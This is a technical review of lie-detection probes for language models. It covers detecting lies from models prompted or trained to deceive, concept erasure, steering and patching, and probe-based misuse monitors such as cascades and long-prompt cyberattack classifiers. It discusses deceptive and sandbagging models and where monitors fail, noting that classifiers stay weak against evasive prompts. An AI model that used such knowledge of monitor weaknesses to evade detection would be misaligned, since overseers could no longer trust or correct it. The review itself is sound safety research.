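*Liars' Bench* (Kretschmar and colleagues, 2025) tests lie detectors on seven datasets containing 72,863 lies and honest answers written by four open models. Al Zami and colleagues report that probes trained on instruction pairs perform near chance on most of these datasets when the threshold is set to flag 1% of ordinary answers. They measure performance by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed.

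Some of this failure may come from errors in the labels. Cooney and colleagues had another language model check the labels in one dataset, in which models are under pressure to give wrong answers to hazardous questions. For Llama-3.3-70B, the checker disagreed with 34% of the "lie" labels and 13% of the "honest" labels. The checker also makes mistakes, but with so many disputed labels, even a good detector could score badly.

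The threshold explains some of the rest. Al Zami and colleagues trained an instruction-pair probe at the middle layer of Llama-3.3-70B. On a dataset where models deny knowing the answers to hazardous questions, the probe reached an AUROC of 0.936 but caught none of the 139 lies at the usual threshold. *AgentDecept* (2026) found a milder version of the same problem with a probe for false claims by agents that use tools. Its AUROC was 0.979, but it caught 56.8% of the positive cases at a threshold that flagged 2% of neutral turns, and only 18.9% at one that flagged 1%.

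Cooney and colleagues separated two changes that could make a probe fail: a new kind of lie and a new origin for the lie. They first tested detectors on 31 models, ranging from 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters, using prompts that told or pressured the models to lie. They then tested the detectors on the 13 models they had trained to hide something. The table compares median results for the trained models with results for prompted lying on the same base models. The follow-up probe reads the activation where the model answers "Did you lie in the last message?" The last detector uses no activations, only the probabilities of "yes" and "no" in answers to unrelated questions.

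| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted | Balanced accuracy, trained | AUROC, prompted | AUROC, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction-pair probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Follow-up probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The two probes rank the trained models' lies equally well, so much of the instruction-pair probe's large drop in balanced accuracy comes from a threshold that no longer suits the scores. A language model that read the written reasoning reached a balanced accuracy of 0.82, but Cooney and colleagues kept only lies whose reasoning showed the hidden belief, which made them easier to detect by reading.

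To find the cause of the failures, they prompted an ordinary model to keep one of the secrets, the user's gender, instead of training it to do so. The instruction-pair probe still had a balanced accuracy of 0.50, so it fails on this kind of lie whether the model is prompted or trained to tell it. The follow-up probe reached 0.85, which suggests that the training weakens it rather than the kind of lie.

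The follow-up probe's training data may help explain the difference. It learned from models that lied and then either confessed or denied it. Honest models also answered "no", so the probe could not recognise every lie from the answer alone.

### Lies and honest answers in the same words

The dataset of denials shows why we have to hold a suspected correlate fixed. In Llama's answers, 125 of the 139 lies deny knowing something, but only 135 of the 2,000 honest answers do. A rule that flags every denial catches 90% of the lies and wrongly flags 7% of the honest answers. Its AUROC is (1 + 0.899 − 0.068)/2 = 0.916, without using any activations.

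Al Zami and colleagues compared two ways of finding a direction for detecting lies without labelled lies. In one, a model plays deceptive and honest characters, and the direction is the difference between the average activations of the two groups. One of several directions they built this way, contrasting characters who falsely deny knowledge with honest counterparts, had a balanced accuracy of 0.910 on the full dataset. It flagged 88% of the lies, but also 95% of the honest denials, so it was detecting denials.

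The second is a knowledge direction. Al Zami and colleagues used 60 questions the model can answer and 60 that nobody can answer, and wrote the same denials into the model's reply after every question. The direction is the difference between the average activations for the two sets of questions, so the wording of the reply cannot contribute to it.

They then kept only lies and honest answers with the same wording. They also scored 1,000 random directions on the same examples, because a random direction can score surprisingly high. On Llama's full dataset, the best 2.5% of random directions scored above 0.926. The table gives AUROCs on the examples with the same wording.

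| Model | Level that 2.5% of random directions exceed | Best main persona direction | Knowledge direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.733 | 0.721 | 0.793 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 0.755 | 0.784 | 0.840 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.584 | 0.550 | 0.602 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.622 | 0.624 | 0.585 |

The knowledge direction beats nearly all random directions on Llama and Mistral, and narrowly does so on Qwen. The Gemma data included only 34 lies, too few to draw a conclusion. The persona directions clearly pass this test only on Mistral.

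Even this test does not rule out a correlate, because the lies and honest denials answer different questions. Questions that the model can answer may differ in topic from those it cannot. A text classifier could distinguish the two groups of questions used to build the direction 95% of the time. An instruction-pair probe at the same layer also scored 0.779 on Llama, which is not clearly worse than the knowledge direction. The results support only the claim that activations contain some information that separates these lies from identical honest denials, and that information may or may not be knowledge.

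### One signal or several kinds of deception

The transfer may be uneven because models have one general signal for deception that current probes isolate badly, or because different kinds of deception produce different signals.

Natarajan and colleagues argue that there are several kinds of deception. They wrote instruction pairs for 16 types, such as bluffing, concealment and white lies, and trained a probe on each pair using Gemma 2 9B. The mean AUROC over ten test sets was 0.689 for the original instruction pair and 0.721 for the single pair that did best on separate validation data. Choosing the best of the 16 pairs for each test set raised the mean to 0.797. The largest gain was on MASK questions where the model knows the fact, from 0.374 to 0.697 with a pair about dishonesty under pressure.

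The 0.797 figure is inflated because they chose each probe using the same data they scored it on. To check how much was luck, they split each test set in half. The best probe on one half was also the best on the other in 45% of cases, compared with about 6% by chance, so which probe did best was not entirely luck. On generated examples of each type, the matching probe was among the top three for 8 of the 16 types and beat the original probe on 12.

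Natarajan and colleagues also trained 2,000 probes with different settings. The choice of instruction pair explained 70.6% of the variation in AUROC, and the choice of layer only 2.7%. They take this as evidence that the probes detect intent to deceive. But the performance of probes that detected the wording of the instructions would also depend heavily on the choice of pair.

Other results favour a shared signal. Scores from six of the 16 probes, including those for evasion, forgery and white lies, correlated at 0.84 to 0.97. When Cooney and colleagues used training data based on the 16 types, the median balanced accuracy across their 31 models fell from 0.84 to 0.81. Balanced accuracy rose from 0.84 to 0.92 on one Qwen model and fell from 0.95 to 0.82 on a closely related one, which would be unexpected if matching the type of deception were the main difficulty.

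Training a probe on several kinds of lie also helps it detect new kinds. In Al Zami and colleagues' tests on Llama, a probe trained on one dataset averaged 0.732 on the others. A probe trained on all but one dataset averaged 0.850 on the one left out, or 0.915 if the dataset of denials is excluded.

However, this shared signal may be something broader than deception, perhaps a willingness to say what suits the situation. With the denials excluded, the direction that transferred best on Llama, at 0.936, came from comparing flattering characters with blunt ones, none of whom was written to be deceptive. A direction can therefore rank many kinds of lies well without detecting deception specifically.

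The evidence seems to fit a mixture of the two explanations. Many prompted lies share a broad signal that is not specific to deception, while lies about knowledge depend at least partly on something else. Natarajan and colleagues recommend choosing a probe for a particular threat and testing it on matching examples. This is sensible under either explanation because nobody has shown that a probe for the shared signal separates lies from harmless text that resembles them.

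### Restricting the probe to components that transfer

If a probe mixes the concept with correlates, removing the directions that carry the correlates should improve transfer. Yoo and Skapars (2026) tested this on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*. They trained on role-playing scenarios and tested on three other datasets. Two concern insider trading, one with a report about the trade and the other with a later confirmation. The third concerns sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on a test.

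Their method uses principal components, which are perpendicular directions ordered by how much the activations vary along them:

1. Average the layer-15 activations over each response and standardise them using only the role-playing data.
2. Find the first 100 principal components of the role-playing activations.
3. For each component, take the eight responses with the highest scores and the eight with the lowest. Ask a language model to describe the contrast and rate from 1 to 10 how well it would generalise.
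4. Repeat the rating and keep the components that receive the highest score both times. The highest score given was 6, and 19 components received it twice.
5. Train a logistic regression on those 19 components, using the role-playing labels.

This process uses no labelled examples from the new datasets. To estimate how much improvement was possible, Yoo and Skapars also ran a search that did use them. At each step, the search added the component that most improved AUROC on the new dataset. They scored the result on examples held out from the search. The probe's weights still came from the role-playing data.

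| Probe trained on role-playing | Insider trading report | Sandbagging |
|---|---|---|
| All dimensions | 0.706 | 0.606 |
| 19 components chosen from descriptions | 0.881 | 0.662 |
| Components chosen using the new dataset | 0.929 | 0.832 |

The descriptions recover 78% of the possible gain on the insider trading report but only 25% on sandbagging. The other insider trading set is a weak test of the method, because the ordinary probe already scored 0.874 there.

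Simpler rules for choosing components worked less well. The 19 components with the most variation did much worse than the chosen ones on both datasets in the table. Choosing the components the original probe weighted most barely changed transfer, as expected if that probe relies heavily on correlates. Ranking components by the weights of a probe trained on the new dataset worked for the insider trading report but fell below chance on sandbagging, which can happen when a component separates the classes in both datasets but in opposite directions.

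The search shows that a direction learned from role-playing can work elsewhere, which gives some support for a shared signal. But the search selected components separately for each dataset, and only five components were selected more than once. Three of those five received the language model's top rating, compared with about 20% of all components. This is encouraging but rests on very few cases.

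The repair has been tested once, on one model with one source of training data. It helped least on sandbagging, where the original probe transferred worst. It also depends on accurate descriptions of the components. Yoo and Skapars inferred what each component represents from 16 responses and did not remove the components from the running model to see whether its behaviour changed.

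## Testing whether the model uses what the probe finds

A probe can detect the right concept without showing that the model uses it. Later layers multiply an activation by weight matrices, and some directions in the activation may not affect the result. If W is such a matrix and d is a direction with Wd = 0, adding any multiple of d to the activation x leaves Wx unchanged. A probe can still read d, because its training doesn't depend on how the model uses the activations.

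To test for use, researchers change the activation while the model runs and observe the output.

### Ablation and repeated removal

The simplest change is to remove the direction. If d has length 1, the ablated activation is

x′ = x − (x · d)d

For example, let the probe direction be d = (0.6, 0.8) and the activation be x = (3, 1). The score x · d is 2.6, so ablation subtracts 2.6 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.56, 2.08) and leaves (1.44, −1.08). The new score is 0.864 − 0.864 = 0. Every ablated activation scores 0, so the probe can no longer distinguish them.

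A new probe often can, because other directions still carry information about the concept. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, therefore repeat the removal:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the property from the activations.
2. Project out the directions it uses.
3. Train a new classifier on what remains, and continue until its accuracy is within one percentage point of always guessing the commonest label.
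4. Let the model finish its computation from the altered activations, and measure its predictions.

They applied this to BERT's final activations. Before they removed any directions, BERT predicted the word at each position with 94% accuracy, because in this experiment it could see that word in the input. As a control, they removed the same number of randomly chosen directions.

| Property removed | Directions removed | Probe accuracy before removal (%) | Word accuracy after removal (%) | Word accuracy, random directions (%) |
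|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 738 | 76.0 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 264 | 92.3 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Type of named entity | 133 | 93.5 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85.1 | 94.2 | 93.8 |

A probe can identify the start of a phrase with 85% accuracy, compared with 59% for guessing, yet removing this information from the model's representations does not make its word predictions less accurate. Removing part-of-speech information reduces accuracy much more than removing the same number of random directions, which serves as the control.

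Elazar and colleagues also conclude that grammatical relations are important for predicting words, but the control weakens this result, because removing any 738 of the 768 dimensions in BERT's activations destroys nearly all the information in them. They also gave the correct labels back to the model as an extra input and retrained its output layer. Accuracy rose to 97% for parts of speech but only to 74% for grammatical relations, so the removal had taken out other information too.

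The results also depend on the task. Removing information about the ends of phrases lowered BERT's accuracy at predicting hidden words from 57.7% to 56.2%, while the random control lowered it to 57.3%. This information may therefore matter slightly for predicting a hidden word, though not for reproducing a visible one.

### Erasing a concept in one step

Repeated removal takes out far more directions than necessary. *LEACE* (2023) introduces least-squares concept erasure, which removes a concept in one calculation. It relies on a theorem about linear classifiers trained with any convex loss, such as the logistic regression loss. Such a classifier can achieve a lower loss than a constant guess if and only if the average activation differs between classes.

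For a property with two values, the smallest change that makes the averages equal is

x′ = x − [δᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ) / (δᵀΣ⁻¹δ)] δ

Here δ is the difference between the two class means, μ is the overall mean, and Σ is the covariance matrix of all the activations, which must be invertible for this version of the formula. The method measures each activation along Σ⁻¹δ, the direction that discriminant analysis finds, and subtracts a multiple of δ. If the activations have zero mean, unit variance and no correlations, the formula reduces to ablating δ. *MidSteer* (2026) similarly proves that, for such activations, steering to delete a concept is a special case of LEACE.

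The guarantee does not cover nonlinear classifiers, and the model's later layers are nonlinear. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that it also does not cover every measure of a linear score. Suppose nine positive examples score 1 and one scores −9, while nine negative examples score −1 and one scores 9. Both averages are zero, but the AUROC is 81/100 = 0.81.

*LEACE* reran the part-of-speech experiment on BERT, one layer at a time. The LEACE method removed 17 dimensions, while repeated removal removed 360. The choice of method also changed which layer appeared to matter most. Repeated removal did the most damage at layer 6, whereas LEACE had only a mild effect until layer 8 and its largest effect at layer 11. The peak at layer 6 probably came from the loss of unrelated information.

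LEACE removes so little that researchers can apply it at every layer in turn. Removing part-of-speech information this way raised the number of bits LLaMA 7B needed to encode each byte of text from 0.69 to 1.73, while removing random directions left it at 0.69. This is strong evidence that the model relies on something the method removed, though that may include more than grammar. Losing part-of-speech information alone should not make a model worse than a predictor that uses only how common each token is, which needs 2.66 bits per byte, but Pythia 12B went from 0.62 to 3.20.

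### Removing more than the concept

Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, object that using a probe to remove a concept also removes features that correlate with it. They prove that a probe can give weight to a correlated feature even when the concept's own features separate the classes perfectly. The proof concerns classifiers that maximise the margin, the distance between the boundary and the nearest examples. If the correlated feature helps separate those examples, using it widens the margin.

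To illustrate one of their cases, suppose the first dimension of an activation represents profession and the second represents gender. A classifier labels people as doctors if the first value is positive, and it ignores gender. In the training data, most of the doctors are men, so the gender probe learns the direction (0.6, 0.8), which tilts towards profession.

| | Original activation | Probe score | After ablation | Classifier's label |
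|---|---|---|---|---|
| Male doctor | (1, 2) | 2.2 | (−0.32, 0.24) | Not a doctor |
| Female doctor | (1, −2) | −1.0 | (1.6, −1.2) | Doctor |

The classifier treated the two doctors alike before the ablation but differently after it. A researcher who saw its accuracy fall would wrongly conclude that it had been using gender. The ablated activations for the man and the woman also still lie at different points on a single line, so another round of removal would reduce both to (0, 0).

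LEACE trains no probe, but it has a similar problem. When it erases gender, it makes the average profession scores of men and women equal, which removes real information about profession whenever gender and profession are correlated in the data. Erasing random directions does not control for this, because those directions are unlikely to line up with a useful correlate. Better controls would be to erase the suspected correlate alone, or to fit the eraser on data where the correlate is independent of the concept.

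### Steering

Steering adds a multiple of the direction to the activation:

x′ = x + αd

Bajwa and Poesio scaled each direction so that α = 1 covers the gap from the average activation without the behaviour to the average with it. This makes directions from different methods comparable. They tried seven values of α from −2 to 2.

A large push in almost any direction will disrupt a model, so a change in the output is not enough for success. The effect should grow with α and exceed that of random directions of the same length. The model should also perform about as well as before on unrelated tasks, and its text should remain fluent.

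Bajwa and Poesio's experiment on sycophancy, here meaning agreement with a user's false claim, shows why fluency matters. Using the difference of means at α = 1, they raised the sycophancy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's replies to maths questions from about 1 to 9.4 out of 10, as rated by another language model. But coherence was rated only 4.2, compared with 9.2 at α = 0.5, where sycophancy had barely changed. At α = 2, sycophancy disappeared and coherence fell to 1, the lowest possible rating. Because the large rise in sycophancy appeared only in partly incoherent text, it is weak evidence that the direction controls sycophancy.

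The researcher also has to decide which output to measure, because steering can change a model's judgement of a conversation much more than its replies in one. When Bajwa and Poesio steered a model towards "high stakes" on real conversations, its answer to whether a conversation was high-stakes moved by 1.34 times the normal gap between the two classes. Ratings of how seriously its own replies treated the situation rose only from 1.7 to 2.4 out of 10.

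### Why the best direction for reading may be poor for steering

The table compares three directions on data unlike their training data. The shift is how much the model's yes-or-no judgement changes at α = 2, as a multiple of the normal gap between the classes.

| Direction | Deception in role-play, AUROC | Deception in role-play, shift | High stakes, AUROC | High stakes, shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
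| Difference of means | 0.654 | 0.35 | 0.737 | 1.34 |
| Logistic regression, averaged over tokens | 0.706 | 0.04 | 0.774 | 0.32 |
| Logistic regression with attention | 0.657 | 0.21 | 0.755 | 0.68 |

For both behaviours, the direction that is best for detection is the worst for steering. The earlier example of discriminant analysis suggests a reason. The two classes there differed on average only in the first dimension, but the best direction for telling them apart was (1, −0.8). Adding it to an activation also lowers the second number, which the concept does not affect. This produces an unusual activation that later layers may not process normally. Adding a multiple of (1, 0), the difference of means, moves the activation straight from one class towards the other.

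The pattern reversed for sycophancy. The best detector was a difference of means at the last token, and the direction from logistic regression with attention steered most consistently. The sycophantic and honest replies were nearly identical until the final answer, so averaging over all tokens diluted the difference, while attention could concentrate on the answer. Bajwa and Poesio steered only with the averaged difference of means, so the reversal may come from how they combined the tokens.

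Probing and steering can also work best at different layers. Probes for high stakes worked best at layer 20, but steering worked best at layers 6 to 10. The model may use a concept mostly before the layer where the concept is easiest to read. All these results come from one model, and Bajwa and Poesio chose the layers using the difference of means, which gives that method a small advantage.

### Patching

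Patching replaces part of an activation with its value from another prompt. In an example from *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023), a researcher saves an activation while running the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in", then inserts it while running the model on "The Colosseum is in". If the model now outputs "Paris", that activation carries information about the location.

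To patch only one direction, the researcher replaces the score along it and leaves the rest alone:

x′ = x + (d · s − d · x)d

Here x is the activation being changed and s is the saved one. If patching succeeds completely, the output becomes what the model would produce for the other prompt. Unlike steering, patching uses a score that the model produced, although the combination of old and new parts may never occur naturally.

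### An interpretability illusion

Makelov and colleagues show that such a patch can succeed even if the model does not normally use the direction. Suppose an activation has two dimensions. The first differs between the prompts, but later layers ignore it. The second affects the output but is zero for both prompts, so it is dormant. The saved activation is (1, 0), and the activation to be patched is (−1, 0).

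- **Patching the whole activation** gives (1, 0). The second number is still zero, so the output does not change.
- **Patching along (0.71, 0.71)** adds (1, 1) and gives (0, 1). The output changes.
- **Patching along (0.71, −0.71)** adds (1, −1) and gives (0, −1). The output changes the opposite way.

The diagonal direction, (0.71, 0.71), differs between prompts because of one dimension and affects the output because of the other. A researcher who tested only this direction would think it represented the concept.

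Makelov and colleagues found such a direction in a model that had to work out which of two people in a sentence received something. They found it in one of the model's multilayer perceptrons using distributed alignment search, which trains a direction so that patching it produces the desired output. Patching the direction scored 46.7% on a measure of how far the model's preference between the names shifted, while patching the whole layer scored −8%. They argue that the residual stream is less prone to the illusion, and they found a direction there that further experiments supported.

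The same numbers could also result if the layer contained two pathways that the model really uses and whose effects normally cancel. Makelov and colleagues consider this implausible because their results suggest that nearly every perceptron layer between two communicating parts of a model would need such a pair. Wu and colleagues rejected Makelov and colleagues' account in a 2024 reply, arguing that its definition of an illusion also covers explanations that researchers would want to accept.

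Whoever is right, researchers can check whether patching part of an activation has a larger effect than patching all of it. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, prove that the effects of patching an activation's perpendicular parts approximately add up to the effect of patching the whole. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the remainder pushes the output back, as in the example above. Training can favour such parts. In a film-review task on Qwen2.5-0.5B, a direction trained to make the desired word as likely as possible moved the output three times as far as replacing the entire input did. Across fourteen models, Tanyel and Ayvaz removed most of this excess at the last activation before the output by training the direction to match the effect of replacing the input.

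A researcher who patches one direction should therefore also patch the whole activation. If patching the direction has the larger effect, the researcher should not count the excess as evidence. Ordinary probes and differences of means are less prone to this problem because researchers don't choose them for their effect on the output.

### Tracing what produces a probe's score

Intervening on a direction does not show how the model computes it. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, traced this computation with transcoders, which are networks that imitate a model's perceptron layers using a small number of active features. Researchers normally use transcoders to trace which features made the next token likely. Palit and colleagues instead traced which features raised the score of a difference-of-means probe. They then removed features that appeared in only one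 of the two kinds of trace, or in both. The results below are for Gemma-2-2B.

| Features removed | Toxicity score | Next token changed | Truthfulness score | Next token changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 102.5 | 0% | 41.9 | 0% |
| Only in the probe's trace | 41.3 | 0% | 29.8 | 25% |
| Only in the next token's trace | 101.8 | 100% | 41.8 | 100% |
| In both traces | 36.5 | 38% | 2.9 | 67% |

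Palit and colleagues conclude that representing a concept and generating text depend on separable circuits. Some of the separation follows from how they chose the features, since each set contains features that matter for one outcome and not the other. The features that appear in both traces account for most of the truthfulness score, and removing them often changes the output. On Llama-3.2-1B, removing the features specific to the truthfulness probe did not change the probe's score. The next token is also a narrow measure of use, because information about toxicity might affect a refusal several words later.

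The traces are more convincing as a way to find correlates. Two features from the first layer carried most of the toxicity signal. One responds to insults about intelligence and the other to expletives and slurs, so the probe seems to depend heavily on individual words. The most informative feature for truthfulness responds to the names of cities and countries, which were common in the training statements. These findings are only as reliable as the transcoders, which can miss features or merge several into one.

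### What positive and null results support

If ablation harms the output more than suitable controls do, the model depends on something in the removed directions, at that layer and for that task. Tests for correlates are needed to determine whether this is the named concept. Successful steering supports the weaker claim that the model can respond to the direction, because steering may produce activations that never occur in normal use. A successful patch is better evidence of normal use, provided its effect is no larger than that of patching the whole activation.

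A null result has many possible causes. The model may hold the same information in another direction, or other components may compensate for the loss. The researcher may have intervened after the model used the information, or measured an output that does not depend on it. With steering, the direction may be a poor one to add, as Bajwa and Poesio's logistic regression direction for deception was.

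The best evidence that a model does not use some information would therefore come from erasing it at every layer and finding no effect. The researcher would need to confirm that new classifiers, including nonlinear ones, cannot recover the information. Erasing another property that the model is known to need should produce an effect in the same experiment, since otherwise the test may be too insensitive to find one.

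## Running a probe as a monitor

A probe can work as a monitor even if the model does not use the direction the probe reads, because a monitor only has to detect its target. But nearly every conversation in real traffic is harmless, so false alarms are a much bigger problem than results on a balanced test set suggest.

### Base rates and thresholds

Suppose 100 of a million conversations are harmful and a probe catches 90 of them. If its false positive rate is 1%, it also flags about 10,000 harmless conversations, so fewer than 1 in 100 of its flags are correct. At a false positive rate of 0.01%, it raises about 100 false alarms, and nearly half its flags are correct. In general,

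share of flags that are correct = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f)

where π is the share of conversations that are harmful, r is the share of those that the probe catches, and f is its false positive rate.

AUROC barely reflects differences between probes at low false positive rates. If one probe catches 90% of harmful conversations at a false positive rate of 1%, another does so at 0.01%, and the two perform identically above 1%, their AUROCs differ by less than 0.01. The share of positives caught at the false positive rate the monitor will run at is a more useful measure.

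Measuring such a low rate takes many harmless examples. A probe that flags none of n harmless examples could still have a false positive rate of about 3/n, the upper end of a 95% confidence interval. Showing that the rate is below 0.01% therefore takes about 30,000 harmless conversations with no flags. Recent traffic can supply them without labels, because almost all of it is harmless. But the harmful conversations in the example add 0.009 percentage points to the share flagged, which is negligible compared with a target of 1% but almost as large as a target of 0.01%.

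### Calibration and costs

A probe is calibrated if its probabilities match real frequencies, so that 90% of the conversations it scores at 0.9 are harmful. A probe trained on equal numbers of positives and negatives will not be calibrated in use, because its probabilities assume that half the traffic is harmful. If scores within each class are distributed as they were in training, the correction is

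real odds = probe's odds × [π / (1 − π)] / [π₀ / (1 − π₀)]

where π₀ is the share of positives in training. A probability of 0.99 means odds of 99 to 1. After balanced training, and with 1 harmful conversation in 10,000, the real odds are 99 × 1/9,999, or about 1 to 101. The conversation has only a 1% chance of being harmful.

This correction leaves the ranking unchanged, so it cannot improve AUROC, but it lets the builder set the threshold according to the harm each type of error causes. If a false alarm causes harm F and a miss causes harm M, flagging is worthwhile when the corrected probability exceeds F / (F + M). If a miss is 1,000 times as harmful as a false alarm, the threshold is about 0.1%.

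The harm from a false alarm depends on what happens after a flag. Business Today's *Anthropic explains how Claude flags conversations that may involve harmful activity* describes a monitor with a reported false positive rate of 1%, in which Claude itself, rather than a probe, assesses each conversation after replying. The rate is tolerable because a flag only leads to a later review. A monitor that blocked 1% of harmless requests would annoy many users.

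### Cyber misuse and very long prompts

Kramár and colleagues built these costs into their measure of error. Their probes for cyberattack requests, published in January 2026, read one middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash. The training set had about 3,200 examples, nearly all short. The test set included all the kinds of data below, including several missing from the training set.

| Data | Error counted | Weight | In training | In validation |
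|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary short prompts | False positives | 50 | Yes | Yes |
| Ordinary long prompts | False positives | 50 | No | No |
| Hard negatives, short and multi-turn | False positives | 2 | Yes | No |
| Short attacks | Misses | 5 | Yes | Yes |
| Multi-turn attacks | Misses | 5 | Yes | No |
| Long attacks | Misses | 5 | No | No |
| Disguised attacks, two sets | Misses | 5 | No | No |

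The overall error is a weighted average of the error rates, Σ wᵢeᵢ / Σ wᵢ. The weights make one percentage point of false alarms on ordinary prompts count as much as ten points of missed attacks, while false alarms on hard negatives, here harmless questions about security, get little weight. Kramár and colleagues chose each probe's threshold to minimise this error on the validation data. They also trained every design from 100 random starting points and kept the version with the lowest validation error. Design affected the error far more than the starting point did. The typical error was 6.4% for a linear probe averaged over tokens and 2.5% for the best design, while choosing among starting points lowered the error by 0.8 points on average.

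The simpler probes struggled most with the change to long prompts. The ordinary long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens, mostly computer code. Averaging token scores lets a long harmless stretch hide a short harmful one, especially at this length. If 50 tokens in a harmful prompt of 900,000 tokens each score 5 and the rest score −1, the mean is −0.9997, compared with −1 for a harmless prompt.

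Those 50 tokens get half the total attention weight only if each has about 18,000 times the weight of an ordinary token, which requires a gap of 9.8 in the attention score q·x. In a 500-token prompt, a gap of 2.2 is enough. Training a probe on short prompts does little to produce the larger gap.

Kramár and colleagues therefore replaced the average over the whole prompt with a maximum. Their designs first pass each activation through a small neural network, giving yₜ for token t. The MultiMax probe has several value directions vₕ, called heads, and adds up the highest score that each one finds anywhere in the prompt:

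s = Σₕ maxₜ (vₕ · yₜ)

The rolling-window attention probe takes an attention-weighted average over each run of ten tokens and then keeps the highest average. For the window ending at token t, j runs from t − 9 to t:

v̄ₜ = Σⱼ e^(q·yⱼ)(v·yⱼ) / Σⱼ e^(q·yⱼ)

s = maxₜ v̄ₜ

In the example, a window inside the harmful request averages 5 regardless of prompt length. The window also suppresses isolated spikes that could set off MultiMax. With equal weights, a single stray token that scores 5 among nine that score −1 gives an average of only −0.4. Taking a maximum still makes false alarms more likely as prompts get longer. If each position independently had a one-in-a-million chance of causing a false alarm, a prompt of 900,000 tokens would raise at least one 59% of the time.

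| Classifier | Long attacks missed | Ordinary long prompts flagged | Overall error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, mean | 99.13% | 0.5% | 6.18% |
| Linear probe, highest moving average | 1.73% | 13.55% | 8.63% |
| Attention probe | 87.88% | 0.0% | 3.53% |
| MultiMax probe | 0.4% | 7.76% | 5.35% |
| Rolling-window attention probe (selected) | 3.03% | 1.23% | 2.64% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 1.34% | 1.17% | 2.38% |
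| Gemini 2.5 Pro, prompted | 13.42% | 0.2% | 2.21% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 6.06% | 0.7% | 2.04% |

Of the probes in this table trained on short prompts, only the rolling-window probe does well on both kinds of long prompt. Adding long prompts to the training data also fixed the ordinary attention probe, but training cost 22 times as much because the activations of million-token prompts do not fit in the accelerators' memory. A developer might accept that cost for one final probe, but it would be a greater obstacle to comparing thousands of designs, as Kramár and colleagues did with AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program to improve its score. The best probe AlphaEvolve found also takes a maximum over tokens and had an error of 2.53%, although the search used some long prompts to score candidates.

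The new designs are not always better. On a collection of public datasets with similar training and test examples, the ordinary attention probe had a median AUROC of 0.983, compared with 0.979 for the rolling-window probe.

The ranking of probes and language models depends on how heavily missed attacks are weighted. The paper says that a rolling-window probe that switches to the MultiMax maximum in use outperforms all the language models. But in its results table, where missed attacks have a weight of 5, that probe has an error of 2.50%, higher than both Flash and Pro. With a weight of 1, used in an appendix, a different rolling-window probe has the lowest error, at 0.87%, compared with 0.94% for Pro and 0.95% for the probe named in the text.

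The stated weights also do not reproduce the printed averages. Applied to the nine error rates in the results table, they give about 3.1% for Flash and 4.2% for the selected probe. Flash has the lowest error under both the printed and recalculated averages, but the probe comes fairly close at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Every classifier tested was still weak against prompts written to evade detection.

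### Cascades

A cascade handles the easy cases with a classifier that needs little compute and the rest with one that needs more. Kramár and colleagues use a probe with two thresholds. It passes prompts that score below the lower threshold, flags those that score above the upper one, and sends the rest to a language model.

In a simpler cascade, the probe can only pass a conversation or escalate it to a second classifier. Suppose that, among the million conversations, the probe escalates 98 of the 100 harmful ones and 5% of the harmless ones. The second classifier then reads about 50,000 conversations, or 5% of the traffic. If it catches 95% of the harmful ones it reads and flags 0.2% of the harmless ones, the cascade catches 93 harmful conversations and raises about 100 false alarms. The 0.2% figure needs checking because the harmless conversations that are escalated are the ones that look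 most harmful to the probe, so a rate measured on ordinary traffic would probably be too low.

Kramár and colleagues found that a cascade of their selected probe and Gemini 2.5 Flash could have a lower error than Flash alone at about one-fiftieth of the cost. The paper gives the share of prompts sent to Flash at the point of lowest error as 8% in one place and about 3% in another. The saving in cost is much better established than the gain in accuracy, because the confidence intervals for most settings overlap and Kramár and colleagues found the point of lowest error by varying the thresholds on test data.

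Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe a similar system at Anthropic that checks for requests related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It also monitors the model's replies. A linear probe reads the activations from all layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5 while the model writes, and escalates about 5.5% of traffic to a classifier fine-tuned from a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5. For these exchanges, the final score combines both:

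final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

The probe has to judge a reply before it is complete, but each training label covers the whole exchange. Suppose two exchanges begin with the same harmless text and only one becomes harmful. An ordinary loss would push the probe towards a probability of 0.5 throughout their shared opening. Cunningham and colleagues instead average the probe's scores over the latest 16 tokens, giving z̄ₜ, and weight the loss at each token:

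L = Σₜ wₜ × loss(label, z̄ₜ), where wₜ = e^z̄ₜ / Σⱼ e^z̄ⱼ

If the averaged scores at three points in a harmful exchange are −3, −3 and 2, the last receives 99% of the weight, so the probe can give the opening a low score with almost no penalty. In a harmless exchange, the same weighting heavily penalises a single confident false alarm. This is appropriate because one flag is enough to stop a reply. In tests on recorded attacks, smoothing and weighting each helped, and combining them worked best. Using all layers worked better than using fewer.

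Combining the probe with the Haiku classifier caught more attacks than combining two separate classifiers. The probe's scores correlated less with the Haiku classifier's scores than the two separate classifiers' scores did with each other, so the probe seems to contribute different information. Cunningham and colleagues tuned the weights of each combination on the test set, but equal weights did almost as well for the probe and Haiku. However, the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the separate classifiers did.

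The table compares this system with three earlier ones. Compute is relative to the oldest.

| System | Compute | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for prompts and replies | 100 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150 | 0.038% |
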